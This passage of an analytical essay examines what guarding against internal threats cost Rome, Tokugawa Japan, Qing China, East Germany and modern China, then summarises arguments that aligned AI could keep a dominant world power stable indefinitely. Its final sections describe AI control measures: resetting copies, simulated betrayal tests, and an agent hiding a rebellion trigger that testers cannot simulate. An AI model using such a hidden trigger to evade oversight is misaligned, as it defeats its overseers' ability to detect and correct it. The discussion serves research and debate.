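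Emperors were in the most danger at the start of their reigns. By the formula that Ramos and colleagues fitted to the reigns, an emperor's annual risk of violent death fell from about 27 percent at the end of his first year to about 1.5 percent in his twelfth. The risk jumped after the thirteenth year and then fell again, but the jump may be due to chance, because only a minority of emperors reigned that long. Emperors who inherited the throne lasted longer on average than those who gained it in other ways. This is only weak evidence that inheriting the throne made an emperor safer, because usurpers tended to appear in the worst periods, when any emperor was in danger.

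These records give mixed support to Sallust's idea that foreign enemies keep a state united. The totals in Ramos and colleagues imply that about 33 of the 106 emperors after 395 died violently, half the earlier proportion. Most of these later emperors ruled from Constantinople and faced threats from Persians, Arabs or Turks. But Byzantine usurpers often blinded their predecessors or shut them in monasteries, which the count of violent deaths leaves out. The years from 235 to 284 are evidence against Sallust's idea, because Romans killed their emperors at an exceptional rate while Persian and Germanic attacks were severe. The attacks may have made matters worse, since they required large frontier armies whose generals could march on Rome.

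It is hard to say whether guarding against internal threats became more expensive in the long run. The number of legionaries stayed roughly the same from Augustus to Vitellius. After the third-century crisis, the government reached further into society than ever before to pay for its armies and administration, according to a passage from the essay collection *Rome and China* quoted by the blogger ahorbinski. Those armies fought both foreigners and one another, so nobody can separate the cost of guarding against internal threats from the cost of defence.

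When Theodosius died, his two sons each took half of the Roman Empire, and nobody reunited the halves for long. Such a division would have ended a singleton's status as a singleton, because it left two agencies at the top. The western half fell to Germanic invaders in 476, and the eastern half to the Ottomans in 1453.

### Tokugawa Japan and the lords' families

The Tokugawa family ruled Japan from the early 1600s until 1868, and the country had much less contact with foreign enemies than Rome did. The head of the family governed as shogun, or military ruler, while the emperor kept his throne but had no real power. But the shogun held only about 15 percent of the arable land, according to *Asia's little divergence* (Sng and Moriguchi, 2014). More than 260 lords held most of the rest, and each ran his own domain and collected his own taxes. Enough of them acting together could have outmatched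 the shogun.

The shogun controlled the lords partly by dictating where they and their families lived. Every lord had to keep residences in his domain and in Edo, now Tokyo, and spend alternate years in each. When he went home, his wife and heir stayed in Edo as hostages. A lord who wanted to rebel had to prepare during his years at home and expect to lose his family once he rebelled.

Ordinary people lived under controls too. Villages paid their taxes collectively, so neighbours had a reason to watch one another, and people needed permission to travel or move house. From 1720 the shogun also put petition boxes in major cities, where subjects could report corrupt officials to him directly.

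Tokugawa Japan went two centuries without a major armed incident after the Shimabara rebellion of 1637–38. Sng and Moriguchi judge that war between the shogun and the lords was not a real possibility until Western countries forced Japan to open up in the 1850s.

Taxes were not low during the peace. Around 1840 the shogunate's revenue was more than 15 percent of income in its own domain, and other lords generally collected more per person. But the shogunate was small as a central government. It had no right to tax the other lords' lands, and only about 15 percent of Japan's people lived in its domain, so its revenue was probably a little over 2 percent of national income.

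The shogunate could manage with so little because the lords paid for the system that kept them obedient. Suppose, for illustration, that they collected a quarter of their domains' output in tax and spent a third of that on the Edo residences and the journeys. That spending would have come to about 7 percent of Japan's output, three times the shogunate's entire revenue. Some of it went on luxuries the lords would have wanted anyway, but almost none of it would appear in the shogun's accounts as spending on security. A singleton that made its provinces pay in the same way could look much cheaper to protect than it was.

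The cost to the shogunate seems to have stayed fairly level. Its land-tax revenue grew with the population until the early 1700s, then both were roughly flat until 1850. The shogunate changed the residence rules very little. In 1722, when it was short of money, it accepted payments of rice from the lords in return for halving the time they had to spend in Edo. It restored the old rule about eight years later. The lords did not rebel during those years, which suggests that the usual requirement was stricter than necessary at the time. But many lords fell into debt, so the burden on them may have been growing.

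The shogunate also expanded very little. It held only the southern tip of Hokkaido, the large island to the north, and left the lords most of their land and taxes. It may have held back out of weakness as much as contentment, because trying to take over the domains could have united the lords against it. Either way, Tokugawa Japan is the best historical example of a state that contained the same internal threat for two centuries without gathering ever more resources.

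But the shogunate had contained the lords without disarming them. American warships arrived in 1853, and in 1862 the shogunate relaxed the residence rules and let the hostages go home. Within six years, an alliance led by two strong domains, Satsuma and Choshu, had overthrown it. Choshu taxed its farm output at about 40 percent in 1840, so it had its own revenue to fight with. Foreign pressure led to both the release of the hostages and the rebellion, so it isn't clear that keeping the hostages would have saved the regime.

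Japan restricted foreign contact for most of this period, much like Caplan's hermit kingdoms. Consistent with his argument, it was very stable internally but eventually at the mercy of countries that had grown faster. A singleton could close itself to new ideas without running that risk.

### Qing China and the problem of distance

China's Qing dynasty had nearly eliminated the threat from usurpers, who had killed many Roman emperors. Six Qing emperors ruled between 1644 and 1850, and each was succeeded by a son. Sng (2011), in *Size and Dynastic Decline*, notes that usurpation was very rare in China from the Song dynasty (960–1279) onwards. By then, officials chosen by examination had replaced the aristocrats whose independent power had threatened earlier emperors.

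The Qing also found a way to choose an heir without letting him build a following. From the 1720s, emperors wrote the heir's name in a sealed document that officials would open only after the emperor's death. This reassured the elite that there was an heir without revealing who he was.

Peasants were a greater threat, and how dangerous they were depended on the officials who taxed them. Sng and Moriguchi built a model to explain why this is a harder problem in a large state. A region produces output Y. The ruler takes a share τ in tax, and the local official illegally takes a further share θ. The peasants revolt if the two shares together exceed some limit r. The ruler audits the region with probability A, which is lower in a larger state because the ruler has more regions to watch. The audit is more likely to catch an official who takes more. In the simplest version, it catches him with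 probability θ² and he pays a fine X. The official then does best by taking

θ = Y / (2AX),

and the ruler, who wants to avoid a revolt, can take only τ = r − θ.

Suppose that peasants will tolerate losing 30 percent of their output, that a region produces 100 units, and that the fine is 1,000. In a small state that audits half its regions, the official takes 10 units and the ruler gets 20. In a large state that audits a quarter of them, the official takes 20 units and the ruler gets only 10. If output grows to 125, the small state's revenue rises to about 22 units per region, but the large state's falls to about 6, because officials have more to gain from extortion and the fine has stayed the same.

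The figures Sng and Moriguchi collected fit this pattern. China proper, the 18 provinces where almost everyone lived, was nearly 90 times the size of the shogun's own domain.

| | Shogun's domain | China proper |
|---|---|---|
| Layers of government | 2 | 4 |
| Local magistrates | 40 to 50 | about 1,500 |
| People per magistrate | 50,000 to 100,000 | 100,000 in 1700, 300,000 in 1850 |
| State revenue around 1840, as a share of income | over 15 percent | at most 2 percent |
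| Estimated corruption, as a share of farm output | about 1 percent in a typical district, 13 percent in one of the worst cases | over 20 percent |

Sng also found that, within China, land tax per person and the number of counties in a given area were higher near Beijing than far from it, even after allowing for other regional differences. Between 1650 and 1850 the population grew from less than 150 million to over 400 million. The state's revenue peaked early in the eighteenth century and then declined while the economy kept growing.

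The emperors tried to watch their officials. They limited magistrates' terms, reviewed their performance every three years, and assigned 56 censors to the provinces to report wrongdoing. Two emperors encouraged ordinary people to send petitions, then reversed the policy when more complaints arrived than anyone could investigate. The number of counties, and therefore of magistrates, hardly changed as the population tripled.

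Official Qing spending on guarding against internal threats was low and did not grow, but the real cost was much higher. The emperor gave up revenue to keep the peasants from revolting, and he tolerated a great deal of theft because he couldn't stop it. According to one estimate that Sng cites, the 1,500 magistrates illegally took about 45 million taels of silver a year in the early nineteenth century, while about 40 million reached the treasury as tax. If the theft counts as a payment for officials' loyalty, the emperor was spending more on loyalty than on everything else combined.

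Size may not be the whole explanation. Confucian ideals also favoured light taxation, and in 1712 the Kangxi emperor permanently froze the head tax. Sng and Moriguchi reply that Japan's rulers shared those ideals but taxed far more. Ma and Rubin propose that absolute power itself keeps taxes low. An absolute ruler can't credibly promise not to confiscate what officials earn. He may therefore choose to pay them little, tax little, and let them keep whatever he has no means of seeing, since they know he can't confiscate income he can't see. A singleton's ruler would also have nobody above him to enforce his promises, so he might have the same reason to keep his administration weak, even with excellent technology for watching it.

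The Qing order in China began to fail before Western countries put serious pressure on it. Public works and famine relief were already shrinking in the second half of the eighteenth century. A large uprising in 1796 exposed the weakness of the army, and Britain won the Opium War in 1842. The Taiping Rebellion, which began in 1850, devastated the southern half of the country and nearly brought down the dynasty. To suppress the rebels, the court had to hand power to the provinces, and it never fully recovered it before the dynasty ended in 1911.

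This is close to what Kant expected, since the government's authority weakened over a huge territory and disorder followed. But Sng attributes the final decline to economic growth in a country that was already too large to monitor. This differs from Kant's theory and means a large state could get into trouble without conquering anything.

A singleton on Earth could now inspect a distant official's accounts in seconds, so distance would matter much less than it did to the Qing. Distance would matter again if the singleton expanded to other stars for security. An urgent report took up to ten days to travel between Beijing and Shanghai, but a signal takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun. The officials or machines governing the new territory would therefore be far harder to audit than any Chinese magistrate was.

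### How much these cases can show

Rome, Qing China and Japan under the shoguns were not true singletons. Two thousand years ago, Rome and Han China together ruled perhaps half of humanity, and the historian Walter Scheidel points out that each claimed to rule the whole world. Rome also bordered a powerful Persian empire for most of its history. The Qing fought long campaigns in Central Asia against enemies who could threaten China. Japan had little to fear from abroad for two centuries, but Bostrom's definition of a singleton requires control of taxation, which the shogun lacked in most of the country. Sng and Moriguchi describe Japan in this period as a league of dictatorships.

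These states' contact with outsiders makes it hard to judge how long they would have lasted alone. Foreigners helped end all three, so Caplan could reasonably say that each would have survived longer without them. Sallust could reply that foreign enemies had also helped hold Rome and China together. The evidence about guarding is less affected because the problems had internal causes. Roman guards sold their loyalty because they controlled access to the emperor, and Qing magistrates stole because nobody could watch them.

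Selection is a more serious weakness, since Rome from Augustus to Theodosius, Tokugawa Japan and Qing China are famous partly because they lasted. Together they ruled for about 950 years, or one fall for every 320 years. Modern autocratic regimes have fallen at a rate of about 6 percent a year, roughly twenty times higher, but because of the selection, this comparison can't show that defeating all rivals makes a state durable. Even if a singleton had only a 1 in 320 chance of falling each year, its chance of surviving the next century would be about 73 percent.

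A less successful example is the Qin dynasty, which conquered the last of the rival Chinese states in 221 BC. Its founder died in 210 BC. According to the traditional account, courtiers forged an order for his eldest son to kill himself, then put a younger son on the throne. Rebellions broke out the next year, and the dynasty had fallen by 206 BC without any foreign invasion.

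## Records of what states spend on watching their own people

Coup statistics and the histories of emperors reveal little about what guarding costs, but modern states have left better records. East Germany's secret police counted its own staff every month, and China publishes a national total for public security spending. These figures help us examine more directly whether guarding stops growing once a population is quiet.

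### East Germany's secret police grew as open opposition shrank

East Germany was a communist state of about 17 million people that existed from 1949 to 1990. Its Ministry for State Security, known as the Stasi, was both a secret police force and a foreign intelligence service. In *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, Gieseke used the ministry's personnel records to work out its size in every year it existed. The table leaves out the Stasi's guard regiment, a military unit, because the early totals omit it. The 1950 figure is an estimate.

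| Year | Full-time staff | Residents per staff member |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2,700 | 6,800 |
| 1960 | 18,500 | 930 |
| 1970 | 35,400 | 480 |
| 1980 | 65,100 | 260 |
| 1989 | 79,600 | 210 |

The Stasi, including its guards regiment, had 91,015 full-time staff in October 1989, about 1 percent of East Germany's workforce. Only about half did police or intelligence work. The others were mostly guards, typists and support staff.

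The Stasi also had about 189,000 part-time informants in 1989, one for every 89 citizens, according to Stasi-Mediathek, the online collection of the Stasi archive. The historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs estimated that the network peaked at 203,000 in 1977, not counting the informants of the foreign intelligence branch. Vollnhals (2009), in *Rezension*, a review of his work, warns that the estimate rests on thin evidence, since reliable totals exist only for 1983 to 1985 and for 1988. Records from one region, Frankfurt an der Oder, give some idea of the trend in earlier decades. The region had 533 informants in 1952, nearly 3,000 in 1965 and almost 5,000 at its peak in 1985. If the national estimate is roughly right, the number of informants stopped growing in the late 1970s, while full-time staff grew by another third.

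The Stasi's staff grew by 123 percent between 1968 and 1982, even as open opposition shrank. In an essay in *The Stasi at Home and Abroad* (2014), Gieseke writes that active resistance declined from the 1950s onwards and that strikes had almost disappeared by the 1970s and 1980s. The opposition that formed in the late 1970s was small and wanted reform rather than revolution.

Gieseke found no direct connection between current dangers and the number of Stasi staff. The Stasi did double its informants within two years of the strikes and protests that swept East Germany in June 1953. But its staff shrank slightly in 1956, the year of the Hungarian revolution, and kept growing after the Berlin Wall closed the main escape route in 1961.

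The Stasi may have helped keep East Germany quiet. Gieseke attributes the disappearance of strikes to constant prosecution, so a smaller force might have faced more strikes. But the country was already stable in the late 1960s, when the Stasi had less than half its 1982 staff. The extra staff brought no visible gain in stability, though the country may have become harder to keep quiet.

East Germans' fear of the state may have faded between generations. Older people remembered Soviet internment camps and the suppression of the 1953 uprising, but those who grew up after the Wall was built did not, and Gieseke thinks they were less traumatised. If fear fades from one generation to the next, a government that relies on it has to frighten people again or watch them more closely. A world power without rivals that lasted for centuries would face this problem repeatedly.

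In the autumn of 1989 the quiet majority joined mass protests, and the regime collapsed within weeks. Stasi surveillance had helped to prevent an uprising, but it had also become a reason to rise up, and the protesters made ending it one of their three main demands.

### Why the Stasi kept hiring

One explanation is that the threat had grown. In the early 1970s East Germany improved its relations with West Germany and gained international recognition, which brought in Western diplomats, journalists and visitors. The Stasi's counter-espionage department in Berlin grew from 256 people in 1968 to 988 in 1982, but this accounts for less than 2 percent of the staff the Stasi added in those years. Regional offices and border controls also had more foreigners to watch, so the full effect was larger. The Stasi was also moving from open arrests towards secret campaigns to ruin opponents' careers and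 relationships, which needed more staff for each victim.

Soviet policy matters more for the Stasi's early years. The Stasi modelled itself on the Soviet secret police, and Soviet officers supervised it closely in the 1950s. By the time the Stasi was adding the most staff, Soviet officers had much less say in how it ran.

There is good evidence that the Stasi also grew for internal reasons. From 1965 its departments drew up long-term staffing plans with generous increases in posts. Between 1968 and 1982 the personnel department grew by 406 percent, compared with 78 percent for the department that watched churches, the state apparatus and the political underground.

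The historian Gary Bruce describes a similar pattern among informants in his essay in *The Stasi at Home and Abroad*. Officers earned promotions and bonuses partly by recruiting informants and meeting them often. In Perleberg, a rural district of about 90,000 people, 18 operational officers ran more than 600 informants and held about seven meetings a day. But at least 40 percent of the district's surveillance operations began with opened letters or tips from people who were not registered informants, such as factory managers and school principals. The proportion was about the same in the 1950s, when the network was much smaller.

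About half of the Stasi's informants belonged to the ruling party, compared with one in five East German adults. Stasi leaders complained that party members were poor at finding out what ordinary people thought, because everyone knew which side they were on. Bruce suspects that officers recruited them because it was easy. Recruiting them may still have been useful to a regime that feared its own officials. Gieseke points out that the Stasi also enforced loyalty among managers, party functionaries and officers, the people most able to stage a coup or defect as a faction.

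Gieseke concludes that the leadership permanently distrusted its population, and that little besides shortages of people and money restrained the Stasi's growth. If it had kept growing as fast as it did between 1968 and 1982, it would have absorbed the entire workforce in about 80 more years. In January 1983 Erich Mielke, the minister in charge, ordered a halt to expansion, citing the country's economic difficulties, budget cuts and a shortage of young people. He added that a large staff was itself a security risk. The earlier cost curve with untrustworthy guards reflects the same risk. The Stasi's staff still grew by up to 2 percent a year until it levelled off in 1987.

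East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, may not have known how large the Stasi was. After his fall, he said that Mielke had told him it had 35,000 staff, and that the true figure surprised him. Gieseke finds this implausible, because a ministry could hardly have set its own size without the leadership. But when the state planning commission asked for the staffing figures in 1989, Mielke got the request dropped. A ruler can't easily decide how much security is enough if the security service controls the information about its cost.

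### China's security budget has grown with the rest of its spending

China's official spending on public security overtook its defence spending in 2011, and many commentators took this as a sign that the Communist Party feared its own people more than any foreign army. Public security spending then rose from 711 billion yuan in 2012 to 1.44 trillion in 2022.

Greitens (2017), in *Rethinking China's Coercive Capacity*, objects that the total means little unless we know what the money buys and how large the task is. The category includes courts, prosecutors and the ordinary police, who deal with burglaries as well as protests. The ministry that runs the police received 57 percent of the spending in 2022. According to a summary by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2017), Greitens concluded that the spending was more limited than most analysts thought, and that this implied a weaker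 capacity for coercion than they usually presumed.

Public security took 5.6 percent of all government spending in China in 2012 and 5.5 percent in 2022. By this measure, the spending looks like steady upkeep. The amount in yuan rose steeply, but China's economy and government budget also roughly doubled in money terms over that decade.

The official total could mislead because it excludes the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, whose budget is secret. The total also changes when the government reorganises. Spending on the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, appeared to fall from 206 billion yuan in 2018 to 124 billion in 2019. Most of this fall was probably an accounting change, because the government had moved the force's border guards to the regular police and its firefighters to a new emergency ministry.

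China's latest budget, which the Ministry of Finance (2026) presented in March 2026, has a figure for defence but no matching one for public security. CCTV+'s *China-Defense Spending Arrangement* (2026) puts defence spending for the year at 1.94 trillion yuan, up 6.9 percent. As CSIS's *Making Sense of China's Government Budget* explains, the annual budget breaks down public security only for the central government, and most of this spending is local. Public security can still be estimated from total government spending, which BOFIT's *China's budget promises no major changes from last year* (2026) puts at 28.7 trillion yuan in 2025, or 20.5 percent of national income. If public security still took 5.5 percent of government spending, it cost about 1.6 trillion yuan, or 1.1 percent of national income. Defence cost about 1.8 trillion yuan in the same year, so it has probably overtaken public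 security again.

The national share has barely changed, but spending per person differs widely between places. In 2012 China spent 2.8 times as much per person on public security in Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang as in the rest of the country, and by 2022 more than three times as much. Beijing is the capital, and the government fears separatism in Tibet and Xinjiang, so officials seem to spend more where they see more danger.

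China is also not a clear case of a state expanding its internal security while its people were quiet. Minzner, in testimony to a US congressional commission, traced the expansion of China's security apparatus to 1989–91, when the Communist Party faced the Tiananmen protests and then watched communist governments fall in Eastern Europe. Protests in China increased over the next two decades, even as living standards rose.

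Local governments paid for 86 percent of public-security spending in 2022, and many are short of money. In 2025 national prosecutors began a campaign against police who raise funds by imposing inflated fines or seizing property, sometimes from businesses in other parts of the country. Like the thefts of the Qing magistrates, these losses don't appear in any security budget, and they may cause some of the unrest the police are supposed to prevent.

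### Whether cheaper watching costs less

If a camera can do the work of ten officers, a government could save money or watch ten times as much. Its spending falls only if the amount of surveillance grows by a smaller factor than the price drops. When the price falls by 90 percent, a government that watches five times as much spends half what it did before, but one that watches twenty times as much spends double.

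In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched records of unrest in China with public contracts to study what local governments did when facial recognition became available. According to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*, the data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million contracts. Police agencies bought more facial-recognition technology and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area. Because places with unrest may differ in other ways, Beraja and colleagues also used local weather, which affects whether people protest, to isolate the effect of unrest, and found similar results.

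They then tested whether the technology reduced unrest. Weather that usually encourages protest led to less unrest in areas whose police had already bought more facial recognition. Areas where other government departments had bought it showed no such effect, so the result is less likely to merely reflect richer or more modern local governments.

Agencies that bought more of the technology later hired fewer police and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. This is evidence that they saved on labour, but it doesn't show that their total spending fell, because cameras, software and analysts also cost money.

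The purchases also improved the technology. Within two years of its first contract with police in an area of recent unrest, a firm was producing about 49 percent more software, including products for commercial customers. If a singleton's purchases had the same effect, each period of unrest would leave it better equipped for the next. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason China is stable.

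In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), the political scientist Xu Xu examined whether digital surveillance replaces payments to citizens by comparing changes in Chinese counties that adopted new police surveillance systems at different times. After adoption, counties spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. Xu attributes this to surveillance weakening the dictator's dilemma, in which a government that can't identify its enemies has to keep everyone reasonably content. Once it can identify them, it may arrest them and give everyone else less.

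On this account, a security budget can rise while the total cost of guarding falls, because that total includes payments for loyalty. In the earlier example, a harsh ruler could not find the 190 hidden enemies among 990 apparently content officials. Suppose the ruler pays all 990 officials 1 unit each to keep quiet. If surveillance that finds all 190 enemies costs 200 units, and dealing with each enemy costs 2, replacing the payments with surveillance cuts the total from 990 to 580, even though the police budget rises from nothing to 580. The officials are worse off without the payments, and some who were content may now become enemies.

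States still need people to carry out surveillance, even as the technology gets cheaper. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that Chinese surveillance still depends on a vast organisation of police, party members and informants, which technology supplements. He estimates that informants may make up around 1 percent of the population, close to the Stasi's ratio in 1989.

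Together with the budget figures, this suggests that China has mostly used cheaper surveillance to watch more. Facial recognition spread widely between 2012 and 2022, but public security's share of government spending was almost the same in 2022 as in 2012. The share might have risen without the technology, particularly if protests had continued to increase.

### How the Soviet Union cut its camps and survived

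When Stalin died in March 1953, Soviet camps and prison colonies held about 2.5 million people. Beria, his security chief, told the other leaders that only about 220,000 of them were especially dangerous to the state. An amnesty freed about 1.2 million prisoners within months. Later releases emptied many of the remaining camps, and the leadership stopped the mass executions and deportations of Stalin's time.

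Soviet leaders had personal reasons to scale back the secret police, since doing so made them safer from it. After removing Beria, they put it under closer party control. The camps were also expensive, and prisoners worked badly.

The reduction carried risks. Prisoners revolted in several large camps in 1953 and 1954. In 1956 the new leader, Nikita Khrushchev, denounced Stalin's crimes in a speech that helped set off the revolution in Hungary, which the Soviet army had to suppress. But the Soviet regime lasted until 1991, so it did not need most of the terror to survive in the decades after Stalin.

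Guarding in the Soviet Union fell greatly and stayed at the lower level for a long time, but it never approached zero. The KGB, the secret police force created in 1954, still employed several hundred thousand people in the 1980s, including border troops. People who remembered the terror may also have needed less watching than people who had never experienced it. The fall therefore does not show that the regime could have managed with little guarding.

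### Secret police built for different enemies

How much safety a ruler gets from secret police depends on how they are organized as well as how much is spent on them. In *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016), Greitens argues that the best design for preventing a coup is a poor one for preventing a popular revolt. A ruler who mainly fears a coup divides the work among rival agencies, so that no security chief becomes too powerful, and staffs them from a trusted group. If the main fear is a popular revolt, a single agency that shares its information and recruits from every part of society works better.

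Rival agencies keep secrets from each other, and officers drawn from a narrow group have few contacts among the people they watch. Greitens finds that security forces with these problems know less about who the real opponents are and use more violence against everyone. In Taiwan, state violence declined after Chiang Kai-shek unified his security agencies and they began to recruit more widely. In the Philippines, it increased as Ferdinand Marcos divided his forces and staffed them with loyalists.

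The Stasi was close to the unified design, since one ministry did most of the work. It was good at collecting information about the public, but a minister who wanted to overthrow the leadership would have had an enormous organisation behind him. A singleton would also face threats from both the public and its own security chiefs. If it set up three agencies to watch each other, and each needed its own informants among the population, it could pay three times for much of the same information. Or it could accept more danger from one side to reduce it on the other, and then a larger budget would not necessarily make it safer overall.

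### What foreign neighbours and rising incomes add to the bill

East Germany spent much of its security effort on stopping people from leaving. From 1961 onwards, 70 to 80 percent of the arrests in Stasi cases involved people who had tried to leave the country. A singleton's subjects would have no other country to flee to or, in Caplan's argument, to admire, so it might need far fewer guards for the same population.

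But East Germany could also send opponents to West Germany. From the 1960s, West Germany paid for the release of more than 30,000 political prisoners, and the East German government expelled some of its best-known critics. A world power without rivals would have no other state to send its dissidents to, so it would have to persuade, imprison, kill or tolerate them.

It is also hard to tell whether a government spends more on security because it feels more threatened or because it has more money. Chinese public-security spending has grown at about the same pace as the rest of the budget, so some of the increase may reflect higher police wages and better equipment rather than a greater sense of threat. The Stasi slowed its hiring when the economy weakened, even though the opposition was becoming more active in the 1980s. In both countries, the security services seem to have grown with the resources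 available to them. Neither record contains a clear example of a government gathering more resources because its security services needed them.

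## The argument that loyal AI would make guarding cheap

Erich Mielke worried that a large secret police was itself a security risk. Any force of human officers poses this risk because officers have interests of their own, which AI guards might not have. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in detail that advanced AI could give a world power as many loyal guards as it wanted and keep them loyal for millions of years.

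They claim that this is feasible and say little about how likely it is. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. When they discuss rebels, they also assume that the ruling institution has uncontested military and economic dominance and can make any number of AI systems that reliably keep its goals. A singleton would start with close to that level of dominance, so most of the dispute is about the assumptions about AI.

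### Ruling without human supporters

The argument starts from two ways that rebellions succeed. Sometimes the army or the security police stage a coup, or let one happen when they could have stopped it, and sometimes the rebels win even though the regime's supporters fight them.

If AI systems that shared the regime's goals commanded the army, gathered the intelligence and ran the power stations, the regime would not depend on anyone who might switch sides. Rebels would have to defeat these loyal systems, which could far outnumber all the people and disloyal AI systems in the world. Strikes would no longer threaten the regime, because it would not need anyone else's work. Opponents could harm it only by acting against it, which is easier to notice than refusing to work.

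Such guards would escape the guardianship dilemma, because they would have no wish to rule and would need no share of the spoils.

All this depends on alignment, building AI that pursues the goals its designers intended. Finnveden and his co-authors acknowledge nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, but they think a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem. It could manage with AI of roughly human ability. It could use slow and wasteful methods, since no competitor would overtake it. Its AI could also get unusual cases wrong, as long as it did the main job. For example, an AI that enforced a ban on certain weapons would not have to decide every borderline case the way its designers would.

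However, a singleton would have this extra time only after defeating its rivals. If it won by racing them to build powerful AI, it would start with whatever AI the race produced. *AGI and Lock-in* concedes that there may be no second chance, and that if alignment fails, misaligned AI would probably rule the world. The result might still be a singleton, but its human founders would not control it.

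### Storing a goal for a million years

Institutions have usually passed on their purposes in writing, which leaves a lot out. Nobody can ask the writers of the Bible what they would think of a new technology. An institution with advanced AI could instead store a whole mind that understands its purpose, and consult that mind about cases the founders never imagined. The purpose could be almost anything, such as keeping decisions democratic or making sure people revere a particular religion.

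Digital copies make this kind of memory very durable. Suppose an institution keeps ten copies of the mind in different parts of the world. Each has a 1 in 100 chance of being destroyed each year, and the institution replaces lost copies every January. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is 1 in 10^20. An eleventh copy makes the chance of losing them all a hundred times smaller. Reliable computing also takes little extra hardware, because the extra amount needed for each operation grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations. Going from 10^20 operations to 10^40 would roughly double that amount.

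This is even better than the most favourable of the earlier cost curves, in which each extra 1 percent of output spent on guarding cut the hazard tenfold. But it covers only accidents that strike copies separately, so extra copies would not protect against an order to delete all of them.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality brings stability. He points out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values change a great deal. Software doesn't die either, but its values often change too, and it "consistently rots". This is a good objection to the idea that anything long-lived keeps its goals, but it is weaker against a stored copy that nobody edits, since software usually rots because programmers change it or because the systems around it change. A singleton could prevent both kinds of change, but only by keeping part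 of its world the same.

### Whether agents can learn and stay loyal

A stored mind can't govern until it learns about the present, and learning might change what it wants. If an AI's goals were kept in a separate file, the institution could protect the file and let the rest of the mind develop. But human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and an AI's might be too. Hanson sees good reasons to doubt that AI will have a separate module for its values.

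Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore describe an institution that could keep its goals even if some of its agents drifted. For an important decision, it would start fresh copies of the original AI, which have had no time to drift, and explain the case to them. A slanted explanation could change the verdict, so different copies would hear the evidence in different orders and then compare their views. The institution would reset agents with routine jobs to a well-tested state as often as the work allowed. An AI engineer that needed long experience couldn't be reset so often, so copies with less exposure to the work would have to approve each new design.

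The institution would also test its agents in simulated crises where they had a chance to betray it. The testers would be at least as capable as the agents, so they could usually spot and remove any clue that a crisis was simulated. But they couldn't simulate everything. For example, an agent might plan to rebel only when it saw the prime factors of a particular enormous number. It could check the factors by multiplying them, but the testers couldn't simulate that situation unless they could find the factors themselves. The proposed remedies are to supervise agents closely whenever something unprecedented appears, and to read their intentions from their internal computations. Finnveden and his co-authors think it more likely than not that an institution willing to commit the resources could build AI transparent enough for this.

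Whoever vets human guards also needs vetting, and so on up the chain. With AI, that chain might cost very little. If one supervisor can check ten agents, and one senior supervisor can check ten supervisors, an endless series of such levels would add only 11 percent to the cost of the agents.

Flaws that all the copies share are a harder problem. Suppose nine AI judges decide a question by majority vote, and each has a 1 percent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 80 million decisions. But if 1 decision in 100,000 triggers a mistake that all nine share, the majority is wrong at least that often, and adding more copies doesn't help. *AGI and Lock-in* recommends voting only as a protection against drift that is effectively random. For systematic errors, it relies on comparing copies that have had different experiences, which works if those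 experiences expose the flaw in some copies but not others.

In an earlier post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson (2011) argues that shared values may also take a lot of resources to maintain. Evolution and human organisations have produced a lot of loyalty in small groups but much less in large ones. The parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, which may change their values, and finding and removing the differences could take a great deal of effort. The institution could avoid this problem by using only short-lived copies of one mind, but it would lose much of the benefit of specialisation, because the mind that is best on average may be worse at each job than a specialist.

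These drawbacks would matter less to a singleton than to the organisms and firms in Hanson's comparison, which had to compete. A world power could get by with mediocre engineers for a thousand years. But it would still give up output for safety, and that loss would not appear in its security budget.

The most extreme way to prevent drift would be to stop learning. If some argument made well-informed copies disagree with the original, the institution could build simple AI systems to recognise the argument and keep it away from the others. It could also ban whole areas of philosophy, or halt technological progress so that its agents never faced a case the founders hadn't considered. If research would otherwise have raised output by 2 percent a year, a century without it would leave the singleton with about a seventh of the output it could have had. That loss might not matter to a ruler whose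 other wants were already satisfied, but for one who still wanted more, it would be a far greater cost than the Stasi ever was.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call their arguments about storing information and defeating rebels solid, and those about alignment and drift "somewhat less certain". They know of no specific credible objection to total stability, but they can't rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a civilisation could achieve it by stagnating completely. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years.

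### What one AI watcher per person would cost

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that a dominant institution could always afford enough surveillance, using the example of assigning an AI of human ability to watch each person constantly. Eight A100s, which are Nvidia chips used for AI, could probably do at least as many calculations per second as a human brain, and renting them cost about 10 dollars an hour in 2022.

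A year has 8,760 hours, so 8 billion watchers at that price would cost about 700 trillion dollars a year. The world produced about 100 trillion dollars' worth of goods and services in 2022. If the price fell a hundredfold, the watchers would still cost 7 trillion dollars a year, which is about 7 percent of that output and nearly three times what the world spent on defence in 2023.

The price of computing has historically fallen 6-fold to 300-fold per decade, according to figures that Finnveden and his co-authors cite. At these rates, a hundredfold fall would take about 8 to 26 years.

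Rental prices have not followed that trend since 2022. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* lists a median price of 1.94 dollars an hour for an A100 in November 2026, or 15.52 dollars for eight. This may not be comparable with the 2022 price, which could be for cheaper capacity that the provider can interrupt. Such capacity now costs about 46 percent less for chips of that generation. The newer H100 costs 3.92 dollars an hour and does about three times as many calculations per second as an A100.

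| Price used | Dollars per watcher per hour | Trillion dollars a year for 8 billion watchers |
|---|---|---|
| Eight A100s, 2022 | 10.00 | 700 |
| The same after a hundredfold fall | 0.10 | 7 |
| Eight A100s, November 2026 | 15.52 | 1,090 |
| The same, interruptible | 8.35 | 585 |
| H100s with the same computing power, November 2026 | 10.45 | 730 |
| Eight A100s at the 2026 price after a hundredfold fall | 0.16 | 11 |

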